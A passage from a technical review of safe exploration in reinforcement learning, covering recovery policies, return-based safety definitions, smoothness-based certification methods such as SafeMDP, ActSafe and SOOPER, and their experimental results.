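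Independence matters for the recovery policy too. The Simplex design falls back on a simple controller that engineers can verify separately from the complex one. In the learned systems, the monitor and the recovery policy usually come from the same model and data, so they tend to fail together. With the M&M's bags, for example, even when the alarm came before the spill, the recovery policy had learned to handle a different kind of bag.

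## Exploring only where recovery is possible

A monitor keeps a system away from states where an error could be fatal, but a learning system has a reason to enter them. It learns little from actions whose results it already knows, so it has to try actions whose results it can't predict, and some of those may do harm.

Common exploration methods ignore this risk. Some occasionally pick a random action. Others, such as the R-max algorithm, treat untried actions as if they gave high rewards, so the learner seeks out whatever it knows least about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) adds that sticking to one bad exploratory plan could do more harm than isolated random actions. Bad exploration may only lose a few points in a video game, but it may fly a robot helicopter into the ground.

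*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) formalizes the conflict. An agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment has to keep trying things, and in a dangerous environment this eventually destroys or disables it. A learner therefore needs some advance knowledge of the dangers, though often very little is enough. Amodei and colleagues point out that someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know almost nothing about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

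Designers often supply this knowledge by hand, for example with a rule that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For an agent that runs a power grid, nobody could write such a rule for every possible failure.

### Free actions followed by recovery

Amodei and colleagues list *bounded exploration* as one of the alternatives, and Mallah's map of the field also includes it. The agent acts freely, but only where even the worst action does limited harm or leaves a way to recover. In Amodei and colleagues' example, a quadcopter flies high enough for a person or another policy to rescue it. With a model and a trusted policy, the agent may even dive towards the ground, as long as the trusted policy can still pull out in time.

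The height needed for recovery depends on the worst action the learner can take. Suppose the learner has control for two seconds, and the rotors can lift twice the quadcopter's weight. If the worst it can do is switch the motors off, the quadcopter falls about 20 metres and needs another 20 to stop. If it can also turn upside down and fly at the ground at full power, it covers 59 metres and needs 176 more to stop, not counting the time to turn over. Both calculations ignore air resistance.

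The action margin turns this idea into a rule:

1. Go to a state with an action margin of at least n.
2. Take n actions of any kind.
3. Run the recovery policy until the system is back in a state with an action margin of at least n, and start again.

The rule is safe if the map is correct. The earlier proof about action margins shows that the system is in a recoverable state after each free action. The recovery policy then avoids the hazardous states on the way back. Each round therefore starts and ends in a state with a margin of at least n and enters no hazardous state in between, so any number of rounds is safe.

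This argument needs several assumptions:

- The list of hazards is complete, and the map includes every possible result of every action.
- The system knows its state at the start of each round.
- The recovery policy takes control after at most n actions, so any delay in the handover counts towards n.
- The installed recovery policy can avoid the hazards from every state that n free actions can reach, and it can get back to a state with a margin of at least n.

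A person may not be a reliable recovery policy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines two self-driving car accidents and attributes both mainly to people not engaging with the safety feature, rather than to a technical fault in it.

A robot needs a way back to continue exploring, but not to stay safe. If it drives into a pit with a flat floor, it can sit there unharmed forever, but it won't learn much more.

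A map can be correct but vague, so the learner still has something to learn. For example, an engineer may know how fast a quadcopter can possibly descend without knowing how to make it fly a loop. The map then lists everything that might result from an action, and the learner finds out what does result and whether it is useful. A vague map gives the learner less freedom, because each extra possible result can reduce the margin.

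In the corridor, cell 4 has an action margin of 2, so the robot can take two free actions from there, enough to reach every recoverable cell. With three free actions, it can also reach cell 1. If it chooses at random, it moves left all three times with probability 1/27, or about 4%. An engineer who tests this for ten rounds has a 69% chance of seeing no falls. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance of at least one fall is about 98%.

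A robot rewarded for novelty would fall sooner than one that moves at random. Once it has visited cells 2 to 6, cell 1 is the nearest cell it hasn't visited, so it will go straight there.

If the robot can check its margin after every action, as a run-time monitor does, it can explore for longer, because a move to the right increases the margin. A fixed count requires the robot to know its state only at the start of each round, so it also suits a learner with slow sensors.

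### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return. The guarantees of most exploration algorithms assume *ergodicity*, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the learner can eventually undo any mistake. A crashed helicopter can't take off again, so these guarantees don't apply to helicopter flight.

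Moldovan and Abbeel's robot starts in a home state $s_0$. It doesn't know the true map $P$, but it has a belief β, which gives a probability for each possible map. It follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$ until somebody recalls it at a random time $T$, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if

$$\text{there is a } \pi_r \text{ such that } \; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_T \mid P,\pi_o}\bigl[\, \Pr(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } s_T \mid P, \pi_r) \,\bigr] \ge \delta$$

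A robot recalled at time $T$ must get home with probability at least δ. The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so an outing lasts about 1,000 steps on average if γ is 0.999.

The definition looks cumbersome, but Moldovan and Abbeel show that three simpler ones fail. The following examples are simplified versions of the problems they found:

- **Listing the safe states.** A bridge holds with probability 0.9 each time the robot crosses it. One trip there and back succeeds with probability 0.81, and two trips succeed with probability 0.66. At δ = 0.8, the bridge is safe for one policy and unsafe for another.
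- **Requiring only that a way back exists.** The way home from a valley is either the north path or the south path, and the wrong one leaves the robot stranded. A way back certainly exists, but the robot doesn't know which one it is. The same return policy therefore has to work across the possible maps.
- **Planning with the average map.** A door on the way home is either locked or unlocked, with equal probability. On the average map, each push opens it half the time, so a patient robot is sure to get through. In reality, a locked door stays locked, and the chance of getting home is only 0.5.

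Moldovan and Abbeel state that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists under their definition is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof turns 3SAT into a maze. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "x or y or not z". In the maze, the robot leaves home and can return only through a series of rooms, one for each clause. Each room has three exits, one for each term of its clause, and an exit is open only if its term is true. The robot doesn't know which variables are true and considers every combination equally likely.

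The robot has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one combination opens an exit in every room, which means the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for judging the trip would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, and nobody knows how to do that. The construction shows only that it is hard to judge a particular trip, since the robot could always stay safely at home.

### A cautious approximation

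Moldovan and Abbeel get around this by planning with the average map after all, but with a penalty for uncertainty. For action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty is

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\bigl[\min\bigl(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $\bar P$ is the average map. The penalty is zero if the robot is sure of the transition probabilities and negative otherwise. They prove that the penalised value on the average map never exceeds the true probability of getting home. A policy that passes the test is therefore δ-safe, though the test may reject some safe policies.

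Suppose the door is unlocked with probability 0.8. Under the average map, the robot needs an average of 1.25 pushes to get through. The penalty for a move that either always works or never works is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per push, or −0.4 over 1.25 pushes. The estimated probability of getting home is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while the true probability is 0.8. The method overestimates the risk by a factor of two here, as it did in Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments.

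The planner first solves an ordinary planning problem to find the return policy with the best penalised chance of getting home from each state. It then looks for the exploration policy expected to yield the most new information while keeping the estimated chance of return at δ or above. Linear programming solves both steps efficiently. After each move, the robot updates its belief and plans again.

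The published algorithm resets home to the robot's current position before each plan. When δ is below 1, each plan may therefore add its own risk of getting stuck, so the total risk over a long expedition can exceed 1 − δ.

### Cliffs and craters

The first experiments used a grid world in which each square has a height from 1 to 5. The robot can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. An explorer based on R-max headed for the most informative squares and got stuck in low places before it had seen the whole map. The safe explorer avoided those drops. In one case it rejected a move because it knew of no way back, then made the move after seeing more of the map and finding a route. On randomly generated maps, the safety constraint increased the share of squares explored, because an explorer stuck in a hole discovers nothing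 more.

In the second experiment, Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on height data from a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. They based the rover on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, which is slow to control remotely because of a 16.6-minute signal delay. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. They gave it 15,000 steps and measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell.

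| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy of the height model) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. It did no better with a constraint of 0.98 calculated from the average map without the penalty. A safety level of 1 was impossible because the rover could never be completely sure of the terrain.

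The comparison covers a single area with no reported repetitions, so the exact numbers mean little. The rover learned nearly five times as much at δ = 0.70 as at 0.98, but this result doesn't account for the added risk, and few space agencies would accept up to a 30% chance of losing the way back. Planning for several seconds per step is fine for a slow rover but too slow for a drone, which could crash in that time.

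### When getting home is the wrong test

A robot can avoid harm without being able to return. Every Mars rover so far has been on a one-way trip, and a crater with interesting rocks might be a good place for such a trip to end. In the earlier example, the robot can never return from C after taking the one-way path from A, but C is the safest place it can be.

The ability to return is not sufficient for safety either. A robot vacuum cleaner can break a vase and return to its dock, which counts as a successful return if the state includes only the robot's position. If the designer adds the vase to the state, the robot can't return to the state in which the vase was whole. But if the designer adds everything, no return is possible, because batteries age and brushes wear down. Somebody has to decide which changes matter, and that is much the same work as listing the hazards.

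Moldovan and Abbeel's method allows other constraints, alone or together. It can limit the probability of leaving a set of states known to be safe, or require the robot to be able to return within a fixed time. A sensible combination is to forbid known hazards directly and also require a way back. Requiring a way back covers hazards that nobody listed, because a broken axle, an empty battery and a deep hole all prevent the robot from returning. This works only if the robot's belief allows for such hazards.

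### Searching for a way back

Hans and colleagues (2008) proposed a method that requires the designer to supply a function that judges whether an action is safe and one backup policy that works everywhere. In *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018) have the system search for a temporary backup instead. Before the system takes an action, their algorithm SHERPA looks for a short series of commands that would afterward bring the system close to a state it has already visited. If SHERPA finds none, the system doesn't take the action.

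SHERPA needs to know only a range for how the system may respond to a command, and it needs a sensor that warns when a fatal state is near. It avoided the dangerous states in a simplified quadcopter simulation. It wasn't sufficient for systems with more complex movement, so Mannucci and colleagues developed a second algorithm that also scores how safe the available commands are.

An earlier paper, *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2016), tested two such scores. It divided the state space into several hundred thousand cells. At each step, the controller predicted where each command could lead if held for three to five steps, and chose the command with the best score. The *operative* score used the sensor's warnings, giving visited cells the highest value and possibly fatal cells a very large penalty.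 The *proximity* score favoured cells close to those already visited.

In one task, a quadcopter had to fly for 300 steps in a room 10 metres square without touching a wall. In the other, an aircraft with a slightly faulty elevator had to stay near its starting altitude for 600 steps without stalling.

| Way of choosing actions | Quadcopter: runs completed | Quadcopter: average steps | Aircraft: runs completed | Aircraft: average steps |
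|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | not reported | 19 | not reported | 60 |
| Operative score | 100% | 300 | 16% | 154 |
| Proximity score | 44% | 161 | 22% | 350 |

The aircraft's controller predicted at most half a second ahead, and the aircraft lost height so gradually that for a long time every prediction looked safe. By the time the controller detected the danger, none of its commands was safe, and it picked one at random. Shields that search only a few steps ahead fail in the same way.

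The proximity score had another weakness. If the quadcopter began with a turn, it kept turning in the same circle for the rest of the run, which was safe but explored nothing new. A rule that keeps a learner close to familiar states also needs something to move it towards unfamiliar ones.

### Learning the way back first

A system can also learn its recovery policy in a simulator before it explores. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, compare this to a hiker who can walk on unknown ground because staying upright works the same way everywhere.

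They first train a *safety policy*, whose only task is to bring the system into a calm state, such as a nearly upright pole on a nearly stationary cart. Two sets of networks estimate how many steps this will take and how close the system will come to its limits on the way. Both give a range of outcomes, and the method uses the worst 10%.

The first estimate, the number of steps to a calm state, is finite if the safety policy can still succeed and infinite if it can't. A neural network smooths out this jump, so some states from which the policy can't recover look merely far from calm. The second estimate, the distance to the limits, corrects this flaw because it changes gradually and is easier to learn.

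In the second phase, a new policy learns to reach randomly chosen goals. For the cart, the safety policy takes over when it would need more than 70 steps to reach a calm state or would come too close to a limit. It returns control when the estimate for the new policy's proposed action falls below 30 steps.

They tested the method on a version of CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and on a simulated Skydio X2 drone that had to stay level inside an invisible box. Acting randomly or doing nothing soon leads to failure in both. They counted any step outside the limits as a mistake.

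| | CartPole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the safety policy | 2 million steps | 2.5 million steps |
| Exploration | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps |
| Runs | 12 (four safety policies, three explorers each) | 9 (three safety policies, three explorers each) |
| Most mistakes in one run | 27 | 7 |

Some runs had no mistakes. An ordinary learner made far more mistakes, but it reached about 98% of its goals on CartPole, compared with 70% for the safe explorer, which avoided goals near the ends of the track. On the drone, the two were almost equal on average. With both CartPole thresholds at 30 steps, no run had any mistakes, but the cart reached few of its goals. With both at 70, it failed often.

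The number of mistakes depended mostly on the safety policy. One of the four CartPole safety policies led to no mistakes with any of its three explorers, while the worst led to more than 25. All the CartPole mistakes happened after the safety policy took over, so the switch came too late. In a typical case, the networks disagreed strongly just before the failure, which suggests that training had rarely covered that situation. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using this disagreement as an additional alarm.

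With pre-training, the failures happen before exploration starts, because the training has to include unsafe actions, as it did for the robot arm and the bag of sweets. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) also makes this point. In a simulator that can restart from any state, these failures use only computing time. But the simulator has to behave like the real machine, and the machine has to behave the same way in new places. A drone's safety policy learned in still air might not work in a strong wind. The 2025 experiments don't test whether the policy works on a real machine, because the exploration also took place in simulation.

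If no good simulator exists, recorded failures can replace it, though someone must first collect them. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses such records to learn where violations are likely, then trains one policy for the task and another for recovery. On a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it balanced successes against violations about three times as well as earlier methods.

Keeping the two policies separate may matter as much as the pre-training. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), starting from a pre-trained policy helped two standard algorithms only in the simplest environment, and sometimes produced a worse policy than training from scratch. The only method that found a safe and effective policy in every environment switched control between the learner and a separate guide.

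A learner can also build on its successes, which requires fewer failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes robots that remember the states from which they have completed a task. They may explore outside this set as long as they can probably get back to it, and each new success enlarges the set. The robots need at least one success to begin, and they may never discover a safe region that they can reach only by crossing an unsafe one.

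## Learning where the hazards are while exploring

Exploring within an action margin is safe if the learner has a correct map of the hazards, but in a new place it has no such map. It can't calculate the margin without knowing where the hazards are, and it may have to enter a hazardous state to find out. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) calls this a fundamental obstacle and groups the research on safe exploration by the assumption each method makes to get around it.

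Stopping an experiment just before an accident may not prevent it, because the learner may already be in an unrecoverable state. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that every policy the learner tries while exploring, not only the final one, has to be safe indefinitely.

### What a learner has to know in advance

A learner needs a safe place to start. If a robot is switched on in a dark building and has no information about it, the floor may give way even if the robot stays still.

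To leave a safe starting region without any risk of failure, a robot needs some assumption that links the states it has visited to those it hasn't. Suppose it is in cell 4 of a corridor and knows that it can stay there. In one possible corridor, cell 3 is ordinary floor, and in another it is a drop. The robot observes the same things in cell 4 of both corridors, so it must behave the same way in both. If it ever moves left, it falls in the second corridor, but if it never does, it learns nothing about cell 3. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the chance of moving left is also the chance of falling in the second corridor.

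*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) considers a learner that cannot use observations from inside its safe region to verify that any action outside it is safe. The paper shows that if this learner remains safe, it earns less reward in every round than the best safe choice would, by at least a fixed amount. If that amount is 3 points, the learner is at least 3,000 points behind after 1,000 rounds.

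The alternative is to accept some failures. As the algorithm in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) learns, the share of episodes with a violation larger than a chosen threshold, however small, shrinks towards zero. According to the paper, safety in every episode is impossible without further assumptions. Occasional failures may be acceptable if the robot only drops a parcel, but not if it can fall off a roof.

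### Certifying ground by smoothness

The most common link is smoothness, the assumption that nearby states are about equally safe. Let $r(s)$ be a measure of safety in state $s$, $h$ the lowest acceptable value, and $L$ the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. A measurement in $s$ then certifies every state $s'$ for which

$$r(s) - L\, d(s,s') \ge h$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two states. If the robot measures a safety of 5, the threshold is 1 and safety falls by at most 2 per metre, everything within (5 − 1)/2 = 2 metres is certain to be safe.

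If the true rate is 4 per metre, safety can fall to 1 after one metre and to −3 after two. On open ground, three quarters of the certified disc lies more than a metre from the robot and may be unsafe. The robot gets no warning, because its measurement was correct. A robot that assumes 4 when the true rate is 2 only loses time, because it certifies one metre instead of two.

Each new measurement lets the robot certify more ground as safe. If safety actually falls by 1 per metre and the robot assumes it falls by 2, the robot can first advance 2 metres. There it measures 3 and can advance another metre, then half a metre, and so on. The true boundary is 4 metres from the start. Each advance halves the remaining distance, so the robot never reaches the boundary, and methods of this kind locate it only to a chosen accuracy.

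The rate $L$ has to come from a source other than the robot's own safe experience. In the corridor, the safety value falls by 1 per cell from cell 6 to cell 2, then by 3 between cells 2 and 1. A robot that estimates $L$ from cells 2 to 6 gets 1. With a threshold of 0, it will certify cell 1 from cell 2, because 2 − 1 is positive, and then slide into the drop. With $L$ = 3, it would have stopped in cell 2. Heim and colleagues' simulated runner also often fell at such abrupt changes. If the safety value can jump at a single point, as at the edge of a cliff, no finite $L$ is large enough.

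### Mapping hazards when the movements are known

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, turned smoothness into an exploration algorithm called SafeMDP. The robot knows where each action leads, but it doesn't know which states are safe. It can take noisy measurements of safety in the states it visits. A Gaussian process converts these into a lower bound $l_t(s)$ and an upper bound $u_t(s)$ on the safety of every state after $t$ measurements. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

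1. Certify every state $s$ for which some state $s'$ in the region already cleared satisfies $l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$.
2. Clear those certified states that the robot can reach in one step from the previously cleared region, and from which it can return there through certified states.
3. Find the *expanders*, the cleared states where a measurement as high as $u_t$ would certify something new.
4. Travel by the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest gap between its bounds, and measure there.
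5. Stop when the widest gap is below a chosen accuracy ε.

Step 2 is a form of Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return. Step 3 saves time, because measuring in the middle of a well-explored plain would usually not let the agent certify anything new.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never visits a state below the threshold. They also prove that after a finite number of measurements it has identified as safe everything it could safely reach, to within ε. The proof requires a safe starting region, a correct $L$ and a limit on how complicated the safety function is. The robot doesn't explore safe ground that it could reach only by crossing a hazard.

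They tested the algorithm in simulation on height data from an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety threshold at 25. One corner of the map had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. Simpler versions did worse:

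- Without the requirement to return, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.
- Without the safety threshold, it drove over the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe move.
- With random moves, it also attempted an unsafe move after some exploration.
- Without expanders it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

The run doesn't test the theorem, because Turchetta and colleagues relaxed the bounds. The theorem needs intervals of $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations on each side of the prediction, with

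$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

where $B$ limits the complexity of the safety function and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can provide. For 525 measurements and a δ of 5%, the second term is about 240,000 times $\gamma_t$. Even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, the intervals would extend almost 500 standard deviations each way, and the rover would hardly move. The experiment used β = 2, or 1.4 standard deviations by the same formula. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies below such an interval about 8% of the time. The experiment also certified states directly from these intervals and used $L$ only to find expanders. Its clean record is therefore evidence about one map, with settings tuned to the task.

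### When the effects of actions are unknown

A robot in an unfamiliar place may not know where its actions lead. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) assume that transitions, rather than hazards, are smooth. Under this assumption, taking the same action in similar states, or similar actions in the same state, leads to similar results. They also assume that the designer knows how fast the results can change as the state or action changes. Each recorded transition then limits where an untried action can lead, and several together narrow the possibilities further.

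The robot starts in a safe region it knows how to move around in. A new state counts as safe if some action there is certain to lead back into the safe region. For example, suppose that shifting the starting position changes the landing position by at most three times as much. If a jump of 2 to the left from position 3 landed at 1, the same jump from position 3.2 must land between 0.4 and 1.6. If that whole range is safe, so is position 3.2. The robot takes an action only if every possible result is safe in this sense.

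These systems are deterministic, so the guarantee is certain as long as the assumed rates are high enough. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's test, it doesn't need a list of hazards.

To explore quickly, the robot chooses the action with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty per move, including the moves needed to get into position. Bıyık and colleagues simulated two robots on a line:

- In *Muddy Jumper*, the ground is firm near the centre and becomes muddier further out, until the robot can't move at all. Random jumps revealed a lot but got the robot stuck after a few actions. The new method enlarged the safe region more efficiently than two other safe strategies.
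- In *Hilly Jumper*, the slopes eventually become too steep for the robot to climb back. The new method again did best, but no method found the whole safe region within 600 actions. A strategy that always went for the largest immediate expansion stayed near one edge from action 220 until the end of a 2,000-action run.

The two tests used only 101 and 139 sampled positions. The method has to explore the boundary of the safe region, and the number of states on that boundary grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The method also doesn't account for noise or disturbances.

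### Planning far enough ahead to see the crash

Sometimes the designer can list the hazardous states, and the learner only needs to find out what leads to them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma) assumes that every unrecoverable state leads to a violation within $H$ steps, whatever the learner does. A planner that looks $H$ steps ahead with a perfect model can then detect every unavoidable violation.

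The planner also has to care enough about the crash to avoid it. Let each step's reward lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, let γ be the discount factor, and let every step after a violation cost $C$ forever. The best an unsafe action can do is to earn $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then pay $C$ forever. The worst a safe action can do, if the system behaves optimally afterwards, is to earn $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action therefore always has the higher value if

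$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma} < \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 for $H$ = 10, 1.7 for $H$ = 100 and 151 for $H$ = 500. Underestimating $H$ can make a crash look worthwhile. Suppose the designer expects violations within ten steps and sets $C$ to 0.2, but one action earns full reward for 100 steps before an unavoidable crash. Its discounted total is 56, which is 63 from the rewards minus 7 from the penalty. The planner will prefer that action to any safe course that earns less than 0.56 per step.

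To allow for errors in a learned model, Thomas and colleagues consider a model that predicts a set of possible next states, which must always include the true one. The planner assumes the worst state in the set, so it never overestimates an action's value. If at least one action in a state still has a value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the planner is certain to choose a safe action there. In states far from the data, the sets may be so large that no action meets this threshold, and the guarantee no longer holds.

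The tested version doesn't meet these conditions. It uses several neural networks and averages their predictions, because assuming the worst case made the learner too cautious to explore well. It also begins with random actions, so it can fail before it has learned anything.

The experiments used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The cheetah must not touch the ground with its head, and the others must not fall over. With $H$ = 10 and five runs per task, the method earned rewards similar to or higher than those of four model-free safe learning algorithms, with a fraction of their violations. Without the penalty, the same learner learned about as fast but failed more often. Larger penalties led to fewer violations and slower learning. Looking further ahead wouldn't necessarily help, because each prediction starts from the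 previous predicted state, so errors build up.

### Pessimism about safety and optimism about information

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, certify whole policies instead of single states, which avoids having to list the states. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and some of them have a cost, such as 1 for a collision. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode stays within a budget $d$. The learner starts with at least one safe policy and keeps a set of models that are consistent with its data so far. In each episode it solves

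$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Bigl[\sum_t \lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f'} J_c(\pi,f') \le d$$

where π is a policy, $f$ and $f'$ are plausible models, $\sigma(s,a)$ is the uncertainty about what action $a$ does in state $s$, and $J_c$ is the expected cost. The learner is pessimistic about safety, so a policy must stay within the budget even under the worst plausible model. It is optimistic about information, so it picks the allowed policy that could pass through the most uncertain situations.

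For example, suppose a delivery robot has a budget of 1. Its models' cost estimates range from 0.1 to 0.2 for driving down a familiar aisle, from 0.2 to 0.9 for driving slowly over a polished floor, and from 0.3 to 4 for crossing that floor at full speed. The robot is not yet allowed to cross at full speed, although this may well be safe. Of the two allowed policies, it chooses the slow crossing because it can learn more there. If the new data narrow the range for full speed to between 0.4 and 0.8, that policy is allowed too. A robot that only maximized reward might never have gone near the polished floor.

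ActSafe explores like this for a fixed number of episodes and then starts to maximise reward. As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy stays within the budget. They also prove that, after enough exploration, the learner finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by safe expansion. Besides the safe starting policy, they assume smooth transitions and costs, normally distributed noise and a known limit on how complicated the transitions are. The number of episodes the proof requires grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

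The budget applies to an average, so if each collision counts as 1 and $d$ is 0.1, a policy that has a collision in one episode out of ten is safe by this definition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes such guarantees as unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses.

As and colleagues tested ActSafe on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, using Gaussian processes as in the theory. ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the average model and an explorer that ignored safety both incurred costs, but they ended with higher rewards than ActSafe.

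The larger experiments had a simulated robot learn from camera images to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes. These drop most of the theory's assumptions:

- The robot sees images, not the full state.
- A small group of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process. Their disagreement serves as the measure of uncertainty, with no proof that the truth lies within it.
- The worst-case calculation is approximate.
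- There is no safe starting policy. The robot first collects data for 200,000 steps, during which unsafe behaviour carries no penalty.

The warm-up makes up less than 5% of all the data, according to As and colleagues, so a full run takes more than four million steps. Over ten runs per task, ActSafe had far lower costs after the warm-up than three other methods, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. In harder versions of the three tasks, where the robot was rewarded only for success, ActSafe exceeded its budget once. It also learned much more than a version that optimized only for reward.

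### Fallback policies and sampled models in 2026

ActSafe may perform badly while it explores because it ignores reward during that phase. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) has the robot pursue reward and information together and gives it a cautious policy to fall back on. Before each action, a monitor adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy, and compares the total with the budget. If the budget is 10 and the robot has used 6, an action with an estimate of 3 goes ahead, but the cautious policy takes over if the estimate is 5.

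The robot trains its new policy inside a learned model. A simulated run ends when the monitor would intervene, and the robot then receives only the reward the cautious policy could still earn. Training therefore favours safe behaviour that earns more. Wendl and colleagues prove that each episode stays within the budget with high probability, and that the average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero.

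The SOOPER method stayed within its budget in all five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from a slightly inaccurate simulator. It also stayed within budget on a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) address the worst-case calculation, which earlier methods had to approximate. They draw random models and allow a policy only if it stays within a slightly reduced budget in every one. With enough models, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth, so the policy is very likely to be safe in reality too.

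In the formula from Vignola and colleagues, the number of models needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables and with the square of $B$, a limit on how far the initial model may be from the truth. For $B$ = 2 and a 5% chance of failure, four variables require at least 9,000 models, and the 45 numbers that their race car observed would require more than $10^{39}$. They call the bound conservative and found that far fewer models were enough in practice. Their car, which used a group of neural networks trained beforehand on real driving data, stayed within its budget in three runs and improved on its initial policy. A version that relied on the networks' average had higher collision costs.

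In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), no update to the policy may use more than half of the margin that the data have confirmed, which limits how quickly the learner can use it up. The rule keeps every policy the learner tries a fixed distance inside the limits, with a probability that falls as the number of updates grows. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports on a system of water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. One level dipped to 44.8% without a safety layer, but the levels stayed within the limits for about 2,000 seconds when the layer was used.

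### Comparing the methods

In the last column of the table, a failure for the first three methods is a single unsafe state or action, while for the other three it is a policy whose average cost exceeds the budget.

| Method | Prior knowledge needed | Kind of guarantee | Largest system tested | Failures during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP (Turchetta and colleagues) | transitions, smoothness of safety, safe starting region | high probability, for every state visited | simulated rover on 8,400 squares | none on one map, with relaxed bounds |
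| Bıyık and colleagues | smoothness of transitions, safe starting region | certain, if there is no noise | simulated robot on a line, 139 positions | none |
| Thomas and colleagues | list of violations, number of steps within which they follow | certain, if the model's sets include the truth; none for the tested version | simulated humanoid | some, but far fewer than the safe methods without a model |
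| ActSafe (As and colleagues) | safe starting policy, smoothness and complexity of transitions | high probability, for average cost | simulated robot with camera images | none in the small tasks; some in the visual ones |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | cautious policy that is safe under all plausible models | high probability, for average cost | real race car; simulated control from images | none reported |
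| Vignola and colleagues | initial model with a known error limit, safe starting policy | high probability, for average cost | real race car, 45 observed values | none reported |

As with a pre-trained safety policy, the count starts only after the prior knowledge has been acquired. ActSafe's visual tests leave out the 200,000 warm-up steps, and in one of its tests SOOPER's cautious policy came from two million recorded steps. The proof in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does cover the algorithm's initial estimation period, but it only limits how large violations can be during that time. After that period, the algorithm has no violations, with high probability.
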